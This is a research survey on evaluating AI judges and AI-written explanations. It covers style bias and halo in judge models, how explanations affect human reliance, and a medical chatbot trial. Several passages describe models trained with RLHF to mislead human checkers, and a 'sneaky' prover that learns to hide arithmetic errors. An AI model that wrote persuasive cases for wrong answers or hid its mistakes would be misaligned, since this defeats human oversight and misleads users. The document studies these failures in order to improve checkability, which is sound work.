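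On average, the seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. The first figure is high partly because Chen and colleagues set each judge's cut-off so that its verdicts would be stable at least 90% of the time. The second figure is more informative, and it ranged from 9% for Llama 4 Scout to 56% for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges are small or low-cost models, so a stronger model might do better.

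Every judge noticed wider claims more often than stronger ones, with averages of 38% and 26%. If a judge doesn't notice that "may" has disappeared, it will often give an overconfident explanation the same grade as a careful one. The experiment shows that the judges often fail to penalise confident wording, but not that they prefer it.

Chen and colleagues had planned to include length in the test but left it out. They tried adding words without changing the meaning, but the three human readers couldn't agree on whether they had succeeded. Some of the early padding did change the meaning, since a phrase like "as is well known" adds a claim. Even after Chen and colleagues filtered out such phrases, one reader still thought that describing something in more detail changed the claim. It may be harder to lengthen a sentence without changing its meaning than people assume when they talk about length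 bias.

### Labels that style can predict

Researchers usually check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with existing labels, often human ones. Chen and colleagues tested how well a program could match such labels using only surface features of the responses, such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedges. For each pair of responses, the program predicted which one was labeled as better. Random guessing would be right half the time.

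| Label set | Where the labels come from | Correct predictions from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Which response the designers made the better one | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | The same | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | The same | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Votes by people | 67.4% |

Chen and colleagues describe this as a range of 55% to 67% across five public sets, but their figures cover only these four. The fifth, HelpSteer2, rates responses one at a time, so it has no pairwise preferences to predict.

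A judge that matched 70% of the MT-Bench votes would beat a program that ignores what the responses mean by less than three percentage points. High agreement with such votes is therefore weak evidence that a judge can assess substance. The voters may have ignored substance, or they may have preferred better answers that were also longer and better organised. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations.

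Trying to remove one bias can also create another. RewardBench was designed to stop judges from succeeding by picking the longer response, but picking the shorter one is now right for 59.7% of the pairs. RM-Bench, which had the lowest figure, instead presents each response in three levels of style and pairs them in every combination, so the better response is sometimes plainer and sometimes more elaborate.

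Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar problem in LFQA, a set of long answers to everyday questions. They could predict 68.1% of the human labels knowing only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each answer. None of the judges they tested predicted the labels significantly better, even though the judges read the answers.

### What evaluators can do about it

A common recommendation is to ask about each criterion separately. When Sunkavalli had six low-cost judges mark each criterion of an essay in a separate call, halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This is direct evidence that separate questions reduce halo, though it comes from only one set of essays.

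The effect on accuracy is less clear. Rao and Callison-Burch had three models judge 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion from seven benchmarks, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Each model judged one criterion at a time in one run and read the whole rubric at once in another. They divided the material into nine groups and compared the two methods for each model in each group, which gave 27 comparisons.

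Four of the 27 comparisons showed a clear difference between the two methods. Reading the whole rubric improved GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 6.1 points on essays by language learners. It reduced Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on the long answers and Gemini's by 4.5 points on HelpSteer2. Of the other 23 comparisons, 16 showed that the two methods were within five points of each other, and seven were inconclusive.

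These results don't contradict Sunkavalli's, because agreement with human labels doesn't measure halo. If the people who marked the learners' essays let an overall impression affect each mark, a judge that did the same would agree with them more often. Asking separate questions also required almost five times as many requests and cost about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini. The extra cost is probably worth paying when the aim is to find out which quality a response lacks, but less so when only the total matters.

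Paired edits take little effort to add to any rubric. An evaluator can take some responses, reformat half of them and put a factual error or an unjustified "certainly" into the others, then check whether the right scores change. The same method can reveal halo effects in a communication rubric, such as a wrong number changing the score for grammar or a bulleted list changing the score for accuracy. A person needs to confirm what each edit changes, as Chen and colleagues found with their padding.

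It also helps if the person judging whether a response is correct doesn't know which model wrote it or how others rated its style. This is easy with a final answer but harder with a proof, because the checker has to read the prose. A partial solution is to show the checker single claims out of context. Chen and colleagues designed a set of labels for which annotators would see one sentence and its evidence but not the response it came from. They haven't yet collected the labels, so nobody knows how much this would change the measured accuracy of AI judges.

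Even a judge that separates the criteria perfectly can be too strict or too lenient. On the Portuguese essays, which are marked out of 1,000, Sunkavalli's most generous judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest averaged 189 below. The judges' correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would barely show this difference. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human marks but failed on the marks from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the strict judges.

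Correcting the judge against human marks on a small sample removes much of this error. Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to estimate each judge's average strictness and adjusted the other marks accordingly. Nova Lite's share of wrongly failed essays fell to 10%, but it now wrongly passed 16%. Across all the judges, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160, or to 167 with only ten marked essays. The remaining error comes from disagreements about particular essays, which no fixed correction can remove. The human marks were also imperfect, as they came from websites where students submit practice essays.

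Asking the same judge several times makes the marks more consistent but not more accurate, so it can't replace this comparison. Using several judges may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the median verdict of three models was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

A correction can also go out of date when the judge model is updated. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark on the same essays by 133 points. Sunkavalli estimates that re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays after each update would have reliably detected four of the five version changes he studied. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have required about 100 essays.

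*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why statistics that don't need human or known answers can't replace this kind of check. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each containing a known subset of ten required points, and often replaced a missing point with a sentence of similar length on the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked each answer against the list of points, and 180 of its replies were usable.

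A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it couldn't distinguish this judge from one that never made a mistake. Comparing the verdicts with the known answers showed that the judge had wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing points and wrongly rejected only 0.1% of the points that were present. The judge was therefore too lenient, whereas most of the essay judges were too strict, so an evaluator can't assume that a correction from one task will suit another. The comparison also showed that five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so improvements to the rubric could start with those items.

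## Do clearer explanations help people decide correctly?

People usually read explanations because they have something to decide, such as which answer to submit, whether to merge a patch or whether to go to hospital. An evaluator who knows the right decision can measure how often people make it after reading the explanation. This is a more direct measure than a rating, which records what someone thinks of the explanation.

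### Appropriate reliance

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting a model's correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. An explanation can reduce one and increase the other, so its overall effect depends on how often the model is right.

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with a model's help. They accept its right answers 90% of the time and its wrong answers 60% of the time. A more polished explanation raises these figures to 95% and 80%. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question means giving the right one, so

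correct decisions = (model's accuracy × acceptance of right answers) + (model's error rate × rejection of wrong answers)

If the model is right 70% of the time, the original explanation leads to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% correct decisions. The polished one leads to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 72.5%.

| Model's accuracy | Original explanation | Polished explanation | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
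| 70% | 75% | 72.5% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 90% |

The polish gains 5 points on right answers and loses 20 on wrong ones, so the two effects cancel out at 80% accuracy, when right answers are four times as common as wrong ones.

In this example, the polish halves how often people reject right answers and how often they reject wrong ones. This moves them halfway towards accepting everything, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. They benefit only when the model is so accurate that they would do even better by accepting every answer. An explanation that improved their judgement would lead them to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, and it would help however accurate the model was.

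Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance judges people by luck. Someone who consults the best doctor in the world and has a bad outcome did not choose badly. Similarly, a person who is right 60% of the time should accept advice from a model that is right 99.999% of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld suggest calling reliance appropriate when the person follows either their own judgment or the model's, whichever is expected to do better.

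Fok and Weld also show that people can rely on a model perfectly and still do badly. In their example, Avery alone is right 80% of the time, Blake 50% and the model 10%. The model's explanations let both people recognise its right answers. With its help, Avery reaches 82% and Blake only 55%. They therefore prefer to measure overall accuracy. Their ideal is complementary performance, in which the person and the model together do better than either would alone.

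### Explanations and human-AI teams

Several early studies seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, which was still below the 87% the AI achieved alone.

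Bansal and colleagues ran a fairer test by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted phrases, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

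On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

That average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, accuracy was 5% higher with the explanation when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

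The study also tested explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with its doubtful recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Knowing that a recommendation is doubtful doesn't tell a person the right answer.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help with decisions only when they make the answer easier to check. If an AI reports that a maze has a way through and draws the path, a person can trace the path much faster than they could solve the maze. The model's factors of 8051 in the earlier example work the same way.

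Whether an explanation helps in this way depends on the question. A path to one exit is little help in deciding which of three exits is nearest, but the shortest paths to all three would show the answer. A highlighted sentence from a reliable source can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't establish that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

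Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw just the AI's recommendations and confidence.

The evidence for this pattern is limited. Fok and Weld did their own classification of the explanations, and only five were checkable. Most of the others showed which features had influenced an AI's prediction, so they were very different from the written arguments that language models produce.

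### Longer explanations

By 2024, researchers were running similar experiments with language models. Those models are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the experiments still provide evidence about how people read explanations.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. The answers, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, were to trivia questions or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Most participants didn't know the academic subjects, so they had to judge mainly by the explanation.

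Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations therefore did not convey all the information the models had about which answers were likely to be wrong.

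A further experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

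Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching the wording to the model's real confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to agree. People's confidence then followed the model's accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, the answer they chose instead was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Being candid about a model's uncertainty can therefore help readers judge how far to trust it, but they may not make better decisions unless they have another way to find the answer.

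### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They chose 12 factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly. Each of the 308 participants then answered eight of the questions with help from "Theta", an invented model whose answers were right exactly half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

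The last two columns combine Kim and colleagues' figures using the formula above. The 90% column assumes people would react the same way to a more accurate model, which the experiment did not test.

| What people saw | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Overall, model right 50% of the time | Overall, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
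| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, so explanations helped overall even when the model was wrong half the time. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw only sources. On these figures, adding an explanation to the sources would help overall once the model was right about 57% of the time.

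The sources were real and mostly accurate, unlike some links that chatbots provide. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported a yes answer to the question about Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. This result rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still,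 it suggests that readers sometimes catch a mistake when an explanation includes figures they can compare, although most people missed it even in short explanations.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

If contradictions help readers notice wrong answers, training a model to win approval could remove the contradictions without correcting the answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for responses that people are likely to approve of.

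One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The other model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one, with the option to run it and write their own tests. The human checkers in research on training models to write checkable solutions also worked under a time limit.

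| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval of arguments about the passages | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of Chatbot Arena voters | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points overall, while correctness barely changed. After the reading model was trained on predicted approval of arguments, people misjudged 58.5% of its answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

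After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, which made them easier to follow and could mislead readers. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The programming model's incorrect programs instead became more complicated and harder to read, so the students relied on writing a few tests, which the programs often passed.

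The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback because its reward didn't include human ratings. Wen and colleagues used the two simplest tests instead, after seeing that people checked programs with simple tests. The test results matched people's verdicts almost as well as people's verdicts matched each other. In a separate run, they rewarded the models for meeting the full standard of correctness. Correctness then improved, and the wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to be a reward that people's limited checks could satisfy, not reinforcement learning itself.

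### Medical decisions with a chatbot

In the experiments above, people saw answers that someone else had requested, but in real use a person also has to describe the problem. A randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested both steps. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest study of the general public using language models for medical decisions.

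The 1,298 participants matched the demographics of British adults. Each received medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Some used one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

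When researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models identified the condition about 95% of the time and recommended the right action about 56% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. People using the same models did much worse. According to the paper's figures, quoted in VentureBeat, they named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% for the control group, and chose the right action in 44.2%. The control group did at least as well at choosing the right action.

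Testing the models alone would therefore have greatly overstated how well people could use them for diagnosis. The models alone scored about 60 points higher than people using them at naming the condition, but only 12 points higher at choosing the action. The models' advice on what to do was wrong more than 40% of the time, so even someone who followed it exactly would often have chosen wrongly.

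The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in return, according to Nature Asia (2026). The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains but not exactly where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the missing details would probably have pointed to gallstones.

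Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to an emergency room. The other called it "a terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The second participant had left out the sudden onset, and GPT-4o did not ask about it.

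The models often suggested the correct diagnosis at some point, but by the end the person no longer considered it a real possibility, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. Bean and colleagues say the models often mixed good and bad suggestions, which people struggled to tell apart. Steyvers and colleagues measured the same difficulty with written explanations.

The trial does not show how much clearer explanations would have helped, because it did not compare two versions of the same advice and some conversations had already gone wrong before the model gave any. Medical knowledge may not be enough to solve the problem. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve 50 physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model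 did well alone.

### Objections to the trial

The trial took place in late 2024, so its models are now old. OpenAI told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Star, that it had retired the version used in the trial. It said its current models were significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more follow-up questions addresses a real weakness, since Bean argues that chatbots should draw out information as doctors do. But OpenAI's figure doesn't measure whether people make better decisions as a result.

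Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that the models were already so accurate that the problem was their interaction with people. This explanation works well for diagnosis, where the models scored 95%, but less well for the choice of action, where better advice could have helped.

Newer models seem to handle medical conversations better. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) describes a test built from 211 mistakes that medical experts had confirmed. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each got at least 39% of the questions right, while GPT-4o got at most 15%. Such a test is bound to be hard, so these scores don't show how often the models make mistakes in everyday use. The test also didn't involve people acting on the answers.

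The setting was also artificial. Ethan Goh of Stanford University said in the same New York Times article that people may ask about invented scenarios differently than about their own health. A person with stomach pain knows where it hurts, but a participant has to remember or look up the scenario's details. The control group worked from the same scenarios, so the invented scenarios alone can't explain why that group named more conditions than the people using models. They may still have harmed conversations more than searches, because a chatbot can ask for details that a scenario doesn't contain.

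The form of the answer can matter too. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, that judged how urgently a patient needed care. Their average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1% when they replied freely to messages written like a patient's, without picking from a fixed list. The result affects how to test a model's advice, but the experiment had no human readers, so it can't show whether people would have followed the advice.

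### How to test explanations on readers

These experiments give evaluators good reason not to use ratings in place of readers' decisions. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well Theta justified each answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. On Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, 63% of people who saw the adaptive explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate. Neither rating measured clarity specifically, but both measured the kind of approval that clear explanations tend to earn.

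Tests also need to include cases where the model is wrong. In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations did better than sources when the model was right (78.2% against 73.4%) but worse when it was wrong (17.2% against 31.8%). A benchmark that removes incorrect work before comparing explanations, as ProofRank does, can't detect this reversal.

If a model is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 100 answers will include about five wrong ones, which may be too few to measure how people respond to them. An evaluator can add more wrong answers and then weight the results to match the model's real error rate, but the choice of wrong answers matters. Wen and colleagues used mistakes the models had made themselves, which are closer to what users will see than the ones Kim and colleagues produced by asking ChatGPT to justify the incorrect option. Too many wrong answers may also make readers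 unusually suspicious, particularly if they learn after each question whether they were right, as Bansal and colleagues' participants did.

The results are more useful if evaluators publish readers' accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers. Anyone can then estimate the effect of the same explanations with a more or less accurate model, as in the table for Theta. Evaluators can compare readers' accuracy with that of people who see only the answer, and with the model's own accuracy. Without the second comparison, explanations that persuade people to accept every answer could seem to improve their judgement.

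## Can an explanation be tested by what a weaker reader can do with it?

Tests on people are too expensive to repeat for every version of a model. A cheaper option is to give the explanation to a weaker language model and measure what that model can then do. Researchers have tried three tasks:

- Prediction: the reader predicts how the explainer will answer a different question.
- Continuation: the reader gets part of the explainer's reasoning and tries to finish the problem.
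- Checking: the reader decides whether the explainer's solution is correct.

Prediction mainly tests faithfulness, because an explanation that states what the model relied on should show how it will behave elsewhere. Continuation tests whether the explanation leaves out steps the weaker model can't supply. Checking tests whether the weaker model can verify the solution, and a solution can pass without showing how the model found it, as the factors of 8051 did.

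### Predicting the explainer's next answer

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is an automatic benchmark for it, built from yes-or-no questions on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring. It excludes questions with objective answers because an explanation could help an observer predict those answers without revealing anything about the model. For example, a textbook passage on calculus would help an observer predict the model's answers to calculus questions, since those answers are usually right.

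Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation, including the models' own written reasons, on two small models. For each test question, GPT-4 read ten similar questions with the small model's answers and explanations, then estimated how likely that model was to say yes. GPT-4 never read an explanation of the answer it had to predict, since that could give the answer away. None of the four kinds consistently improved GPT-4's predictions over a control without explanations.

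Newer models do better on a related test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. In one task, the model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A predictor model then reads about a patient who differs in one or two features, and predicts the first model's answer with and without the explanation. The score is

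normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes. If they are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

An explanation might help only because it describes a sensible approach to the task, which most models would follow anyway. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 models. Across the five families, borrowed explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of it comes from a reasonable account of the task, whoever writes it. The remaining gain is statistically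 reliable, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders can't see.

The averages also don't show how misleading some explanations were. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

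### Completeness and soundness

Checkability has a formal definition, which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted from the theory of interactive proofs. In that theory, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that has no reason to trust it. Here the prover writes solutions to problems, and the verifier accepts or rejects them. A prover is checkable by a verifier if two conditions hold:

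- Completeness: for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Soundness has to cover other provers because a way of writing isn't checkable if an equally capable model could use it to get wrong answers accepted. The two opaque answers about the shop's price fail this way because the assistant would have to accept both or reject both.

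No real verifier meets these conditions perfectly. Kirchner and colleagues therefore measured how well their verifier recognised correct solutions and how hard it was to fool. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, even if a step was faulty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the same theory to a person reviewing an answer, and sets separate limits on wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

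### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, turned the definition into a training method. They built on a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021 and tried on toy problems. The new version used school mathematics problems with known answers. Both players came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. A prompt told the prover to be either helpful or "sneaky". Each round had three steps:

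1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples of both.
2. The prover practised against this verifier. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the sneaky role, it earned them for convincing but incorrect solutions.
3. The prover's new solutions joined the verifier's training examples, so a trick that had worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

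Both models returned to their original weights at the start of each round, and only the collection of examples carried over.

In theory, any solution that fits the prover's role must earn the prover more than any solution that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the more convincing one must earn more. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game is in an equilibrium where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover makes its best response. The proof assumes that the prover could learn any mapping from problems to solutions, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium.

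Kirchner and colleagues found that a looser reward worked better in practice than one closer to the theoretical order. Under the looser reward, solutions with below-average verifier scores received −1 whether or not they fitted their role. Above-average solutions received their score if they fitted the role and the negative of that score if they didn't. Under the stricter reward, helpful and sneaky solutions remained easy to tell apart by style. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise which role had produced a solution instead of learning to check it.

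OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, gives an example of how the sneaky prover's deception changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round, the sneaky prover wrote that five times 9 is 36. After three rounds, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 15 × 5 = 75. This arithmetic is correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking the solution against the question.

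### Results on school mathematics

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover solely to get the right answer. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Later in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible.

In the main human test, 75 paid reviewers had 45 seconds to judge each solution. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. This result is more direct evidence about correctness-only training than the earlier grammatical counts, because it measures readers' performance. However, it comes from a single set of easy problems, and reviewers with more time might have done better.

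| Prover | Accuracy on the problems | Reviewers' accuracy in judging its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | Lowest | High |
| Trained only for correct answers | Highest | Lowest |
| Helpful prover after the game | In between | About as high as before training |

Reviewers judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, the game had made the model more accurate, and reviewers judged its solutions about as well as they had judged those of the original model, which had learned from human-written derivations.

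The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the prover trained for correctness alone. This shortfall is the legibility tax, the accuracy lost by training a model to be checkable as well as correct. Kirchner and colleagues say they might have overestimated the tax, because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text.

The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge over the rounds, which suggests that people and the small verifier miss some of the same errors. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten reviewers had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice should have improved their accuracy, but fatigue could have reduced it.

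### Separating the solver from the writer

One way to avoid the legibility tax is to have one model solve the problem and another write the explanation. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a solver only for correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in checkable form without changing the answer. A sneaky translator wrote convincing cases for wrong answers, and a smaller verifier learned to tell these from the faithful rewrites.

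This required a different definition of completeness. Under Kim and Lee's definition, the verifier must accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct, so a model can fail to solve some problems and still be checkable. The original definition required the model to solve them all.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
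| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained with a method like the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy could hardly fall. This shows that a model can rewrite solutions without losing accuracy, but not that the rewritten solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test this with people, and report only that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

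The comparison with the original game may also exaggerate the benefit of separate models. The prover in that game had to write its checkable solution without a chain of thought (the working a model writes before its final response), which Kim and Lee say could have been another main cause of the loss. Many current models already reason before they write the answer users read, so their loss may differ from the one measured in these experiments.

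The translator had to defend the solver's answer even when it was wrong, which was 43% of the time. In Kim and Lee's theory, the honest translator must then persuade the verifier to accept a wrong answer, just as the sneaky one does.

Their practical reward only partly changes this. When the solver is wrong, a translation with an above-average score loses points in proportion to that score, but one with a below-average score always gets −2. With four attempts per problem, the standardised score can't exceed about 1.7, so an above-average defence of a wrong answer still gets a higher reward than a below-average one. Rewriting could also remove signs of a mistake, such as the contradictions that revealed wrong answers in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues.

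### Continuing a partial solution

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studies the reasoning that models write before their answers. It uses about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic questions from a law school admission test.

The efficiency measures were length, redundancy (the share of steps that closely resemble an earlier one) and backtracking (how often the model reverses or changes its approach, as judged by another model). These measures penalise unnecessary text but not missing steps, so a trace containing only "the answer is 5" would score perfectly on all three.

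Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a measure they call transfer utility. They cut correct traces at many points, gave the beginning to a weaker model, and had it finish the problem. The main score is the weaker model's average accuracy across all the cuts. Another score measures how evenly the weaker model's first successes are spread along the traces, which penalises models that reveal the answer all at once. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion).

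| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity (1 = shortest) | Rank for transfer (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 |
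| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

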